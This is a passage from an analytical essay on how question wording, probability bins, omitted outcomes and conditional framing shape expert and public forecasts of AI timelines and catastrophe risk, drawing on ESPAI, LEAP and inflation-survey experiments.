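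After testing the questions on people, the team also suspected that respondents misread them in two ways. First, respondents may include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. If so, we would expect them to name manual jobs as the last to be automated, but they mostly didn't. The most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), science (77), healthcare (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Apart from healthcare, these are mainly desk jobs, so leaving physical work out of HLMI would not make them easier to automate.

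Respondents may also have taken "automation of labor" to mean an economy that has actually replaced its workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Adoption could take decades, particularly where professions can resist it. But if respondents generally added time for adoption, their dates for ordinary jobs would be later too, and in 2016 the medians for truck drivers were only 10 to 13 years. Those estimates are too short to include a long delay for trucking, but respondents could still have added one for surgeons or for the economy as a whole.

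### Do stricter definitions give later dates?

Respondents may also read "every task" loosely, as something like "nearly everything". Surveys with explicitly weaker definitions should produce earlier dates, so they offer a rough test of this.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that defined HLMI as a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The survey used the same no-disruption instruction as ESPAI. The 170 respondents put the 50% date at 2040, although the 29 from a list of the most-cited AI authors put it at 2050. Müller and Bostrom later regretted leaving "most" vague, since it could mean most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. Asking about professions clearly did not push the date into the next century, but "most" also allowed respondents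 to leave out the hardest ones.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, reused that definition after asking people to judge whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation within two decades. The 50% date was 2061 for AI experts, 2065 for robotics experts, and 2039 for readers of a news website, who judged the same occupations. Thinking about specific jobs is therefore not enough to produce a date as late as those given for FAOL, at least when the definition requires only most jobs and respondents don't have to name the last one to be automated.

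For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked new respondents in 2019 when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The respondents gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 ESPAI answers with the same method, the stricter "every task" definition gave 2058. They also asked people from the 2016 survey the strict question again. The 49 whose answers could be matched moved from 2062 to 2076. Their new date is 16 years later than the one new respondents gave for the weaker definition, but the two groups weren't randomly assigned, and with only 49 people the shift from 2062 could be chance.

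In a 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people about several thresholds. The median respondent expected an even chance of AI systems collectively doing 50% of paid human tasks in 10 years, 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years.

| Survey | What machines must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
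| Walsh, 2017 (AI experts) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 90% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2043 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | 99% of paid tasks, as well as a typical human | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (new respondents) | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | 2060 |
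| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 (recontacted) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2076 |

Respondents who see several thresholds give later dates for higher ones. This is a weak test of understanding, because the percentages rose from one page to the next and made the expected pattern obvious. This order mostly disappears across surveys. The forecasts for "most professions" and "every task" are both 2061, and the forecast for "every task" in the 2016 survey is earlier than the one for "99% of tasks" in the 2018 survey.

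Differences in respondents and question format could hide a real effect of strictness. For example, Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only the fixed-probabilities format for these dates, and Zhang and colleagues found that this format shortened the predicted time to HLMI by 57%. But the 2016 ESPAI used both formats, so correcting for format would probably make the 99% date even later and widen the reversal. The simplest reading is that many people who see "every task" on its own do not think about the last 1% of tasks. The FAOL questions make them do so, which would explain why only those questions produced very late dates.

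### An experiment that could separate the causes

A future survey could vary three features independently: whether the question is about tasks or occupations, whether it includes the no-disruption instruction, and whether respondents first estimate dates for four examples and name the hardest case. In the task versions, the examples would be tasks and the hardest case would be the last task to become automatable. With as many respondents as in 2023, each of the eight combinations would have about 350 people, and each feature could be tested by comparing two groups of about 1,390.

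If people normally forget the hardest cases, naming one in the HLMI question should make the HLMI date much later, and asking about FAOL without the examples should make the FAOL date much earlier. If the difference comes from thinking about occupations, the gap between the two dates should remain with or without examples. Removing the instruction about disruption from the HLMI question would show how much respondents fear a disruption.

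Misreadings need a different test, because the survey instructions already say to ignore adoption and some respondents may miss this. After respondents give their dates, researchers could ask whether they had included physical work and whether they had pictured machines that could do the jobs or machines already doing them. Researchers could also ask whether machines might be able to do every task while still being unable to do some job. Anyone who answers yes and can name the job has found a real difference between the two questions. AI Impacts may already have some evidence, since in 2016 and 2022 it gave some respondents an optional box for comments on how they had interpreted the questions.

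## How the choice of bins moves probabilities

ESPAI respondents also estimate how good or bad HLMI will be for humanity by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Offering three outcomes or ten instead of five may change how much probability they put on the worst one.

The outcomes, or bins, that a question offers form a partition. Partition dependence is the tendency of a probability judgment to change with the number and placement of the bins, even when the event stays the same. The usual explanation starts from how people assign probabilities when they know nothing. If ten people apply for a job and we know nothing about any of them, it is natural to give each a 10% chance. This equal division is called an ignorance prior, and it depends on how we count the possibilities. If we count only two, that an applicant named Kim gets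 the job or that she doesn't, an equal division gives her a 50% chance.

An equal division of probability can influence people's answers, even though hardly anyone would settle on 50% after noticing nine rivals. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed event the same probability, then adjust towards what they believe, but not far enough.

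### One event, two ways of counting

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others how likely it was that the hottest day next week would be Sunday. The event is the same, but the first wording suggests two possibilities (Sunday is the hottest or it isn't) and the second suggests seven, one for each day. Splitting probability evenly across the possibilities gives an "ignorance prior" of 50% for the first wording and about 14% for the second.

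Their first experiment had 94 participants and three such pairs of questions, about the weather, a sports league and the stock market. When the wording suggested all the days, teams or stocks, 49% of answers matched an equal division of probability among them, compared with 19% when the wording suggested a yes-or-no question (results tabulated in Ding and Feldman, 2025, *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*).

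Fox and Rottenstreich also tested whether the wording about days makes any event seem less likely. They asked for the probability that the warmest day of the week will be a weekday, an event for which counting days gives the higher figure. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so the ignorance prior is 71% for people who count days and 50% for people who count two outcomes, yes and no. The mean answer was 72% with the wording about days and 61% with the yes-or-no wording, although only 42 people took part.

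The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. In another experiment, 73 participants read part of a recommendation letter for a job applicant and estimated her chance of getting an offer. The median estimate was 40% with a yes-or-no wording and 23% with a wording that brought the other applicants to mind. Finally, 144 people chose between a safe option and a riskier bet that one stock would rise more than the others in an index. With the yes-or-no wording, 23% chose the bet, compared with 11% with the other wording, but the difference is significant only on a one-sided test.

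Ding and Feldman repeated these experiments with 603 Americans recruited online, after reviewers had accepted their plan. Each participant saw every scenario in random order, with the same kind of wording throughout. The effects were smaller than in the original. They found the expected difference for the job applicant, the sports team and both weather questions, though the sports team result appeared in only one of their two tests. They found no clear difference for the stock, and 21% of people given the yes-or-no wording chose the bet, compared with 24% of those given the other wording. Partition dependence therefore seems to affect the probabilities people state, but the evidence that it affects their choices is weak.

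### A model with one free parameter

A simple formula captures the idea of starting from equal shares and adjusting too little:

reported probability = w(k/n) + (1 − w)p

Here n is the number of bins, k is the number of bins that make up the event, and p is the probability the respondent would report without any pull from the bins. The weight w measures the pull towards giving each bin an equal share. As w rises from 0 to 1, the reported probability moves from p to k/n.

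Suppose a respondent's unbiased probability of a catastrophe is 3%, and w, the weight she puts on an equal split across the bins, is 0.1. With two bins, the equal share is 50%, so she reports 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 50% = 7.7%. With five bins she reports 4.7%, and with ten she reports 3.7%.

The pull raises probabilities below the equal share and lowers those above it. It matters most for small probabilities. In a two-bin question with the same w, an unbiased 80% falls only to 77%, whereas an unbiased 3% more than doubles. Designers can also change the answer by splitting the catastrophe bin. If they replace it with two narrower bins and leave the other four alone, the catastrophe's combined equal share rises from one fifth to two sixths, and the respondent's total for it rises from 4.7% to 6.0%.

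To estimate w, researchers need answers about the same event under two partitions. Subtracting one equation from the other removes p, so w is the difference between the answers divided by the difference between the equal shares. This also works with the mean answers of two randomly assigned groups, in which case it gives the average pull. Ding and Feldman's means imply the following values:

| Event | Equal share: yes-or-no, other wording | Mean answer: yes-or-no, other wording | Implied w |
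|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 31.9%, 26.7% | 0.15 |
| One of seven teams wins the scoring title | 50%, 14% | 27.7%, 25.1% | 0.08 |
| One of 30 stocks rises the most | 50%, 3% | 19.8%, 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 56.8%, 66.9% | 0.47 |
| The applicant gets a job | 50%, 10% | 59.9%, 47.5% | 0.31 |

The average pull among the same 603 people ranges from 0.04 to 0.47 depending on the question, so we can't apply the w from one question to another. Part of the variation may arise because the wording only hints at how to count the possibilities. Even with the yes-or-no wording, a third of participants gave Sunday a probability within five points of one seventh. Respondents are less likely to overlook a list of bins that they have to fill in.

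Fox and Clemen show that three other explanations can't fully account for partition dependence. A bin may remind people of an outcome they had forgotten, they may be unsure what it covers, or they may guess from the list what the researcher wants to hear. Earlier researchers had offered these explanations for a similar effect in diagrams of the possible causes of a fault. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people expressed their uncertainty as a range, giving a lower and an upper probability for each event, and these also depended on the partition.

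This model produces the drift towards 50% in the fixed-years format if a respondent treats each date as a separate yes-or-no question, with two bins. A respondent might instead see the three dates as dividing the future into four bins, including one for "later or never". Equal shares would then give HLMI a 25% chance by the first date, 50% by the second and 75% by the third. All three figures are higher than the actual medians, so this pull also can't explain why the fixed-years format produces later forecasts.

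### Five long-run outcomes of HLMI

For the five-outcome question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and give a probability for each kind of overall long-run impact on humanity. In 2016 the medians were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad. The first three are at or close to 20%, the share each outcome would get in an even split. A strong pull toward an even split would produce such medians, but respondents could also reasonably believe those numbers. The lower medians for the two bad outcomes show that most respondents did not just divide the 100% evenly.

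The 2,704 people who answered this question in 2023 gave the extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%, compared with 16.2% for the direct question about AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment. It seems the first figure should be higher, since human extinction is only one example of an extremely bad outcome.

The number of bins could explain why the direct question has the higher mean. It has two outcomes, yes and no, so the equal share for catastrophe is 50%, compared with 20% in the five-outcome question. If we assume, for illustration only, that the questions differ only in their number of bins, then w is (16.2 − 9) / (50 − 20) = 0.24, and the unbiased mean is about 5.5%. Both means that Grace and colleagues report would then be too high, and the direct one would be about three times the unbiased mean.

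The same calculation for 2022, when the means were 14% for the five-outcome question and 15.7% for the direct one, gives a w of about 0.06 and an unbiased mean of nearly 14%. To fit both rounds, the pull would have to quadruple in a year while the unbiased mean fell by more than half. Only 149 people answered the direct question in 2022, so that estimate of w has a standard error of roughly 0.06, which is too small to explain the difference from 0.24. Between the rounds, the mean for the five-outcome question fell by 5 points while the mean for the direct one barely moved. The number of outcomes can't have caused the fall, because it was the same both times.

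The medians suggest that the bins have no effect. In 2023 the median was 5% for both questions, which gives w = 0, but rounding to 5% could hide a small pull.

The individual answers also show that the pull can't be 0.24 for everyone. Under the model, someone with that pull can't give any of the five outcomes less than 4.8%, because the equal share alone contributes that much. But about 42% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome less than 5%, and 36% gave 0% to at least one of the two extreme outcomes, which the model allows only if their pull is zero. For the average to be 0.24, the other 64% would need an average pull of about 0.38. That could be true, but the bins would then have no effect on more than a third of respondents and a strong effect on many others.

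Several differences in wording could also contribute to the gap between the questions:

- Respondents to the five-outcome question assume that HLMI exists. This excludes any future in which weaker AI wipes out humanity first, while the direct question covers all AI advances. But it also removes the chance that HLMI never arrives, which should make the five-outcome figure higher.
- Someone might consider permanent disempowerment bad but not extremely bad, or even think that people could live well under machines that make all the important decisions. She would count that outcome in the direct question and put it in a different bin in the other.
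- Respondents to the direct question think only about catastrophe. In the five-outcome question they also have to find probability for the good and neutral outcomes, which may remind them how likely those are.

Each respondent answered both the five-outcome question and one of the three extinction questions. Someone who has just given 5% for an extremely bad outcome may repeat that figure for extinction to be consistent, which would make the gap smaller than if separate groups had each answered only one of the questions.

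Even a modest pull would change how to interpret the 5% medians. Grace and colleagues suggest that, because the answers to the two questions are close, extinction or similar disempowerment may account for most of the probability people give to "extremely bad" outcomes. This is reasonable if the bins don't matter. But with w = 0.1, a direct answer of 5% corresponds to an unbiased probability of zero, and a five-outcome answer of 5% corresponds to about 3.3%. The probability of extremely bad outcomes would then come entirely from outcomes other than extinction or disempowerment. That conclusion is implausible, but it shows how much the interpretation of a small probability depends on w.

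A two-outcome version of the five-outcome question would separate the effect of the bins from the effect of the wording. A random half of respondents would divide 100% between "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and "any other outcome", still assuming that HLMI exists. Their mean for the extremely bad outcome should be about 7 points higher than the other half's if w is 0.24, and about 2 points higher if w is 0.06.

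### Inflation forecasts with randomised bins

Economists have run this kind of experiment on forecasts of inflation. Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, started from a question in the New York Federal Reserve's survey of consumers, in which people divide 100% among ten ranges for inflation over the next 12 months. The two end ranges are deflation of 12% or more and inflation of 12% or more. Of the other eight, the four nearest zero are 2 percentage points wide and the rest are 4 points wide. In December 2021, when US inflation was about 7%, the team randomly assigned 1,301 Americans to this scale or one of twelve variants, with about 100 people on each.

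Some variants changed the number of bins near the centre and left the overall span alone. The last column applies the model to the results:

| Inflation range | Bins in the range: original, variant | Mean probability: original, variant | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2% to 2% | 2 of 10, 4 of 12 | 13.0%, 17.3% | 0.32 |
| −4% to 4% | 4 of 10, 2 of 8 | 34.5%, 26.6% | 0.53 |
| −8% to 8% | 6 of 10, 2 of 6 | 68.5%, 58.9% | 0.36 |

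In each case, people assigned more probability to the range when it was divided into more bins. The first difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance. But a variant with 14 bins, which divided the centre even more finely, raised the probability assigned to inflation between −2% and 2% to 20.5%, and chance is unlikely to explain that increase.

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, then tested both scales in June 2022, giving the original to one randomly chosen group of households and the 14-bin scale to another, with more than 1,350 households in each. The probability given to inflation between −2% and 2% was 5.7% on the original scale and 8.8% on the 14-bin scale. The Germans gave this range far less probability than the Americans had, but the finer bins multiplied it by about the same factor, 1.54 in Germany and 1.57 in the United States.

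These experiments also show that the model is too simple. Becker and colleagues gave some people a compressed scale, whose closed bins covered −3% to 3%, and others a stretched scale, whose closed bins covered −48% to 48%. On average, people put probability in about six of the ten bins on either scale. If their beliefs hadn't depended on the scale, they would have needed fewer bins when the bins were wider. The model doesn't fit this behaviour either, because any pull towards equal shares would put some probability in every bin. A more realistic model may be that people rule out a few bins and then spread their 100% over the rest.

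The width of the bins determines much of the uncertainty that people seem to express. Doubling the width roughly doubled the average standard deviation of an individual's inflation forecast, from 3.1 to 6.1 percentage points. Becker and colleagues warn in the 2026 journal version of their study that such forecasts may produce spurious changes in reported inflation uncertainty.

Moving every bin down by 12 points also raised the average probability respondents gave to deflation from 9% to 36%, and moving every bin up by 12 points lowered it to 3%. This is a problem for central banks that centre their scales on zero. *Personalizing probabilistic survey scales*, by Becker, Duersch and colleagues, shows that such scales distorted households' answers during the high inflation of 2022 and 2023, biasing estimates of both average expectations and uncertainty.

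After filling in the bins, the American respondents said whether they expected inflation or deflation and gave a single best estimate. Becker and colleagues found that moving the scale did not significantly affect either answer. On each shifted scale, at least 93 of the 98 or 99 people expected inflation, including on the scale centred on 12% deflation. This suggests a compromise between the two views of what survey answers represent, in which people can have a fairly stable best guess but construct the probabilities around it from the scale in front of them. Similarly, an AI researcher might be confident that HLMI will turn out well but have no particular probability in mind for the worst outcome until she sees the list of outcomes.

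Becker and colleagues also consider whether respondents are reasoning sensibly. A central bank presumably knows something about inflation, so people may take the centre of its scale as a hint about what to expect. Moving the scale down by 12 points lowered the mean forecast by 5.9 points, but moving it up by the same amount raised the forecast by only 2.6. This difference fits the explanation, because a simple mechanical pull would work equally in both directions. However, people who had learned something from the scale should also have changed their best estimates. ESPAI respondents could similarly take the presence of human extinction on the list as a hint that the survey team considers it a serious possibility.

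Other ESPAI questions require respondents to choose a single bin. One concerns the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within a few years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent put the probability that this argument is broadly correct at 41–60%. People tend to prefer the middle of a scale, which could keep the median in place even if opinions changed. Respondents could also have remained unsure. Changing the range of the bins for a random half of respondents would help to distinguish these explanations.

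### Whether knowledge reduces the effect

AI researchers know more about AI than the average household and are more used to probabilities. In two of Fox and Clemen's five studies, partition dependence decreased as people knew more about the subject. But in another it appeared among leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities, so familiarity with probability is not enough to prevent it.

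The inflation experiments offer less support for the idea that subject knowledge helps. Becker and colleagues measured education, financial literacy and knowledge of the Federal Reserve's inflation target, and found little evidence that people who scored higher were less affected by the scale. But with about 100 people per scale, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. They also cite a 2022 study by Glas and Hartmann of professional economic forecasters. When the bins became half as wide, the forecasters spread their probability over only slightly more of them, so their forecasts looked noticeably more certain.

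Knowledge of AI could help more with some ESPAI questions than with others. A researcher who has spent years on speech recognition can draw on that experience when she estimates how soon machines will transcribe speech as well as people. She has much less to go on when she divides 100% among the long-run effects of HLMI, which nobody has observed, so an equal split across the bins is most likely to influence her answer to that kind of question.

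## Answer sets without "never" or "none of these"

In the inflation experiments, every possible rate fell into some bin, wherever the designers put the boundaries. Other questions omit a plausible outcome or cover it only with a vague "other". Respondents who think that outcome is possible have to put its probability elsewhere, and a classic experiment suggests that most of them don't notice.

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated what share of starting failures each branch accounts for. Those who saw the whole diagram gave "all other problems" about 8%, and gave the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism 39% in total. Others saw a version without those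 three branches. The failures from the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

People assigned the rest to the branches still shown. The battery's share, for instance, rose from 26% to 43%, which matches the result of deleting the three missing branches and scaling up the others to total 100% (26 / 0.61 = 43). People answered much as if a car could not fail in the ways the diagram left out. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

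If the answers omit an outcome with probability m, and people rescale the others to total 100%, they will report p / (1 − m) for an outcome whose probability is p. If the missing outcome has a 20% chance, 40% becomes 50%. The same formula gives an outcome's conditional probability, assuming the missing outcome doesn't happen. Surveys can reasonably ask for conditional probabilities, as long as respondents and readers both know what they are assuming.

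### Dates that assume arrival

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a roughly monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy, so the institute tries to write questions that it can later score.

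In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panellists forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

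Panellists first gave the probability that more than half of the LEAP panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance of it happening this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of it happening by 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 80% and 2047.

The institute's heading for this result says that a majority of experts think AGI will come this century and gives 2050 as their median forecast. A reader could easily take this to mean that the median expert gives AGI a 50% chance by 2050. To get the overall chance, we have to multiply by the chance that it arrives at all this century:

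P(by year t) = P(by year t, if before 2100) × P(before 2100)

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall, with an 80% chance of arrival | Overall, with a 70% chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 17.5% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 52.5% |

The first two columns of percentages come from the experts' medians, and the last shows the same dates if the experts had been less sure that AGI would arrive. With their actual 80% chance of arrival, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, assuming a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures. With 70%, it would reach 50% in about 2063, and with anything below 50%, it would not reach 50% this century.

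Multiplying medians gives only an approximation. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 100%, 80% and 60% chance of arriving this century. If it does arrive, they give it a 50%, 30% and 80% chance of coming by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 50%, 24% and 48%, and the median of those is 48%. The institute has both answers from each panellist, so it could multiply them person by person and publish the result next to the conditional date.

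A two-part question solves the problem of the missing "never" option in the survey on machine consciousness. A LEAP panellist who thinks AGI has a 40% chance of happening can give that probability in the first part and then give dates that make sense in the second.

The condition makes LEAP's dates hard to compare with ESPAI's. The 2023 ESPAI date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2047, only three years before LEAP's conditional 2050, but ESPAI did not ask people to assume that HLMI would arrive. Without that assumption, LEAP's date is about 2057, so the fairer comparison gives a gap of ten years. LEAP's milestone is also easier than HLMI in most respects, since it leaves out physical work and lets the AI cost more than people do, so we would expect its date to be earlier. The two surveys were three years apart and used different respondents and question formats, and we can't tell from the comparison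 which of these differences matters.

Asking people to assume that an event will happen changes their answers more when they are less sure that it will. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Asked to assume that such an event occurs, experts gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. The overall chance by 2035 is therefore about 31%, so someone who remembers only "50% by 2035" overstates it by more than half.

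### Slow, moderate or rapid

LEAP's first wave, in the summer of 2025, included a question about AI progress by the end of 2030. Panellists read three scenarios, each several paragraphs long:

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI can do about half of those that take an experienced person 8 hours | AI can do almost all of those that take 5 days or less | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
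| Research | Breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Novels | Drafts need heavy rewriting | Mainstream publishers could release them after normal editing | AI writes at the level of a Pulitzer winner |
| Household robots | They make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | They do this in any US home, as fast as most people | They do this anywhere in the world, and fix the plumbing |

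The scenarios describe what AI is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it, and an ability counts only if AI can perform it about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional. On average, the experts gave 28% to the slow scenario and 23% to the rapid one, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario an average of 14%, and the public gave it 26%.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the list has no scenario slower than "slow". Bouchard considered even "slow" close to AGI and wanted the lowest option to be one in which AI stagnates or improves only a little. In support, Bouchard cited a forecast on the website Metaculus that a reliable general household robot would not arrive until mid-2032.

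One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, said the question asked panellists to forecast which scenario people would consider "best matching", so a world with hardly any progress would count as "slow". The author also noted that some people held the opposite view to Bouchard's, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. That scenario has looked easier to reach since then, at least for software. By May 2026, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take human experts about three hours, according to the institute's timelines report.

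The author is right that every outcome has a place, but "all other problems" also covered every cause missing from the car diagram, and people still gave it far too little weight. A panellist who reads about robots loading dishwashers under the heading "slow" may not consider a future without such robots. She may also take the scenario as a hint about what well-informed people regard as slow.

It is also hard to tell from the result how many panellists were thinking of stagnation. The original report described the 28% as the chance that progress will "plateau at close-to-current levels", although the scenario includes several abilities that AI did not have in 2025. An extra arm could measure the effect of adding a fourth scenario with almost no progress. The two lowest scenarios together should get about 28% if panellists were already counting stagnation as "slow", and more if they were overlooking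 it. The report's author said LEAP is running framing tests and will publish more about them.

A second objection concerned how the institute described the results. It announced a 23% chance of a rapid scenario in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cancer cures. But a scenario can be the best match without everything in it coming true. If AI outperforms every software engineer and speeds up research enormously, while robots still struggle with dishwashers, many people would still choose "rapid" as the best match. The chance that everything in the description happens is therefore lower than the chance that "rapid" is the best match. The author accepted this and agreed to add the qualification.

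### A share of the panel or a probability

The most serious problem is that the question asked what percentage of LEAP panellists will choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario is. Bouchard compares this with an election forecast, in which a predicted 55% of the vote is not a 55% chance of winning. Another forum writer, titotal, worked through the consequences for LEAP, and Bouchard credits titotal with persuading the institute that it had made an error.

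The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress by 2030. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, she still expects 15% to choose it, because some of her colleagues are easily impressed. She could defend three different answers:

- 20%, her probability that progress will be rapid.
- 15%, the share of the panel that she thinks most likely to choose "rapid".
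- 28%, the average share she expects across both futures (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 15%).

The best answer depends on the scoring rule. Murphy and colleagues score both probabilities and single-number estimates by squared error, and the average, 28%, minimises the expected squared error. A panellist who follows the incentives perfectly would therefore report a number 8 points higher than her probability of rapid progress. If they scored by absolute error instead, her best answer would be 15%.

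Bouchard's other analogy goes slightly too far. In it, people are asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Bouchard argues that, since the volcanologists will nearly all agree, someone who considers an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%. But under squared-error scoring the best answer is the expected percentage, which is about 51% because there is a 51% chance that nearly all will say yes and a 49% chance that almost none will. The expected share equals the probability of the event whenever the panel is sure to be unanimous and correct. Volcanologists would nearly meet that condition, but AI experts choosing between three long descriptions probably wouldn't, given how much people disagreed in 2025 about whether the slow scenario had already happened.

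If panellists did report expected shares, we can work backwards to a probability, but only by guessing how the panel will vote. Let s be the reported share, a the share expected to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share expected to choose it otherwise. Then s = pa + (1 − p)b, so the probability of rapid progress is

p = (s − b) / (a − b)

The reported 23% is consistent with several different sets of beliefs. The probability is about 12% if a = 80% and b = 15%, about 21% if a = 90% and b = 5%, and about 33% if a = 70% and b = 0%.

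Panellists may not have reported expected shares. The instructions before the scenarios ask them to "select which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views", which is a different task from predicting how others will vote. The scenarios then run to more than two pages. Murphy and colleagues explain in a footnote that they averaged the answers because respondents "assign probabilities that sum to 100%", so even the survey's designers sometimes thought of the answers as probabilities. They also dropped a question about AI in schools because panellists had interpreted it in opposite ways. The 23% probably averages answers from panellists who interpreted the question differently.

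A survey of economists gives a rough idea of how different the answers might be. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and reported the answers as each person's probability that the world will end up in each scenario. Economists gave, on average, 61.4% to moderate or rapid progress, leaving 38.6% for slow progress, about 11 points more than LEAP's experts gave it. LEAP found few differences between economists and other experts, so profession alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But the surveys had different participants and took place at different times, and only a randomised comparison could show how much of the gap comes from the question.

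### The institute's reply and the later waves

The institute's main defence is that it needs questions it can score. In 2030, people may disagree about which scenario has come true, and then nobody could say whose forecast was right. A panel vote produces a number, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts and compare forecasters. The report's author acknowledged that some people find this unintuitive, but defended it as an incentive for panellists to answer well.

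That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but it doesn't explain why the institute left out the direct question. In the same wave, it asked panellists for the probability that AI's impact by 2040 will reach each level of a "technological Richter scale", where credit cards are a technology of the decade and electricity a technology of the century. The institute told panellists it would never resolve this question because the answer is subjective, and offered prizes for the best explanations instead. It could have asked for the probability of each scenario in the same way and asked about the vote separately, much as titotal proposed.

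The author also described LEAP as a portfolio of questions, most with measurable answers. This is a fair defence of the wider report, because the scenario question is only part of the evidence for one of its main findings, that the median expert expects much slower progress than AI company leaders do. The median expert also expected the number of US white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by the end of 2030, below the 6.8% that recent trends would give but far from the collapse that some of those leaders have predicted.

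Bouchard records that the institute had corrected its report by December 2, 2025. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but it doesn't show how each panellist understood the question when answering.

Later waves have mostly avoided the problem. The AGI question in the eighth wave still depends on what panellists will say, but it asks for the *probability* that more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. That event either happens or doesn't, so the institute can score the answer and readers know what the percentage refers to. This probability may still differ from that of AGI itself, since a panel could recognise AGI late or announce it too early. The eighth wave was also the first to repeat a question from the first wave, and the institute chose the Richter scale, for which panellists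 give probabilities directly.

In the ninth wave, the institute used the scenarios as conditions. It asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, first assuming slow progress by 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. For the period to 2100, the median expert answered 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. Panellists did not have to predict anyone's vote. But combining the two figures into one overall risk requires a probability for each scenario and a risk figure for moderate progress, and the 28% and 23% from 2025 can't serve as those probabilities.

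## Breaking a catastrophe into causes or into steps

LEAP's ninth wave divided the risk of an AI catastrophe according to how fast AI progresses. Forecasters can also divide the catastrophe itself into causes or steps. Any one cause, such as people losing control of an AI system or using one to design a virus, is enough for a catastrophe, while the steps must all happen. If no two causes can occur together, the overall risk is the sum of their probabilities. For steps, it is the product of their probabilities, each estimated given that the earlier steps have happened.

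Listing causes tends to raise the overall estimate, while multiplying steps tends to lower it. Both effects could come from forecasters shifting their answers toward 50%. Suppose a forecaster shifts every yes-or-no answer a tenth of the way from her real belief to 50%, which is the pull from two bins with w = 0.1. If she believes that each of four causes has a 2% chance, the total is 8%, but she reports 6.8% for each and her answers add up to 27%. If she believes that each of six steps has a 95% chance, the chance of all six is 74%, but she reports 90.5% for each and the product is 55%.

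The effect on steps reverses if the steps are unlikely. When she believes each of the six steps has a 30% chance, the same habit raises her answers to 32% and their product from 0.07% to 0.11%.

### Why naming causes adds probability

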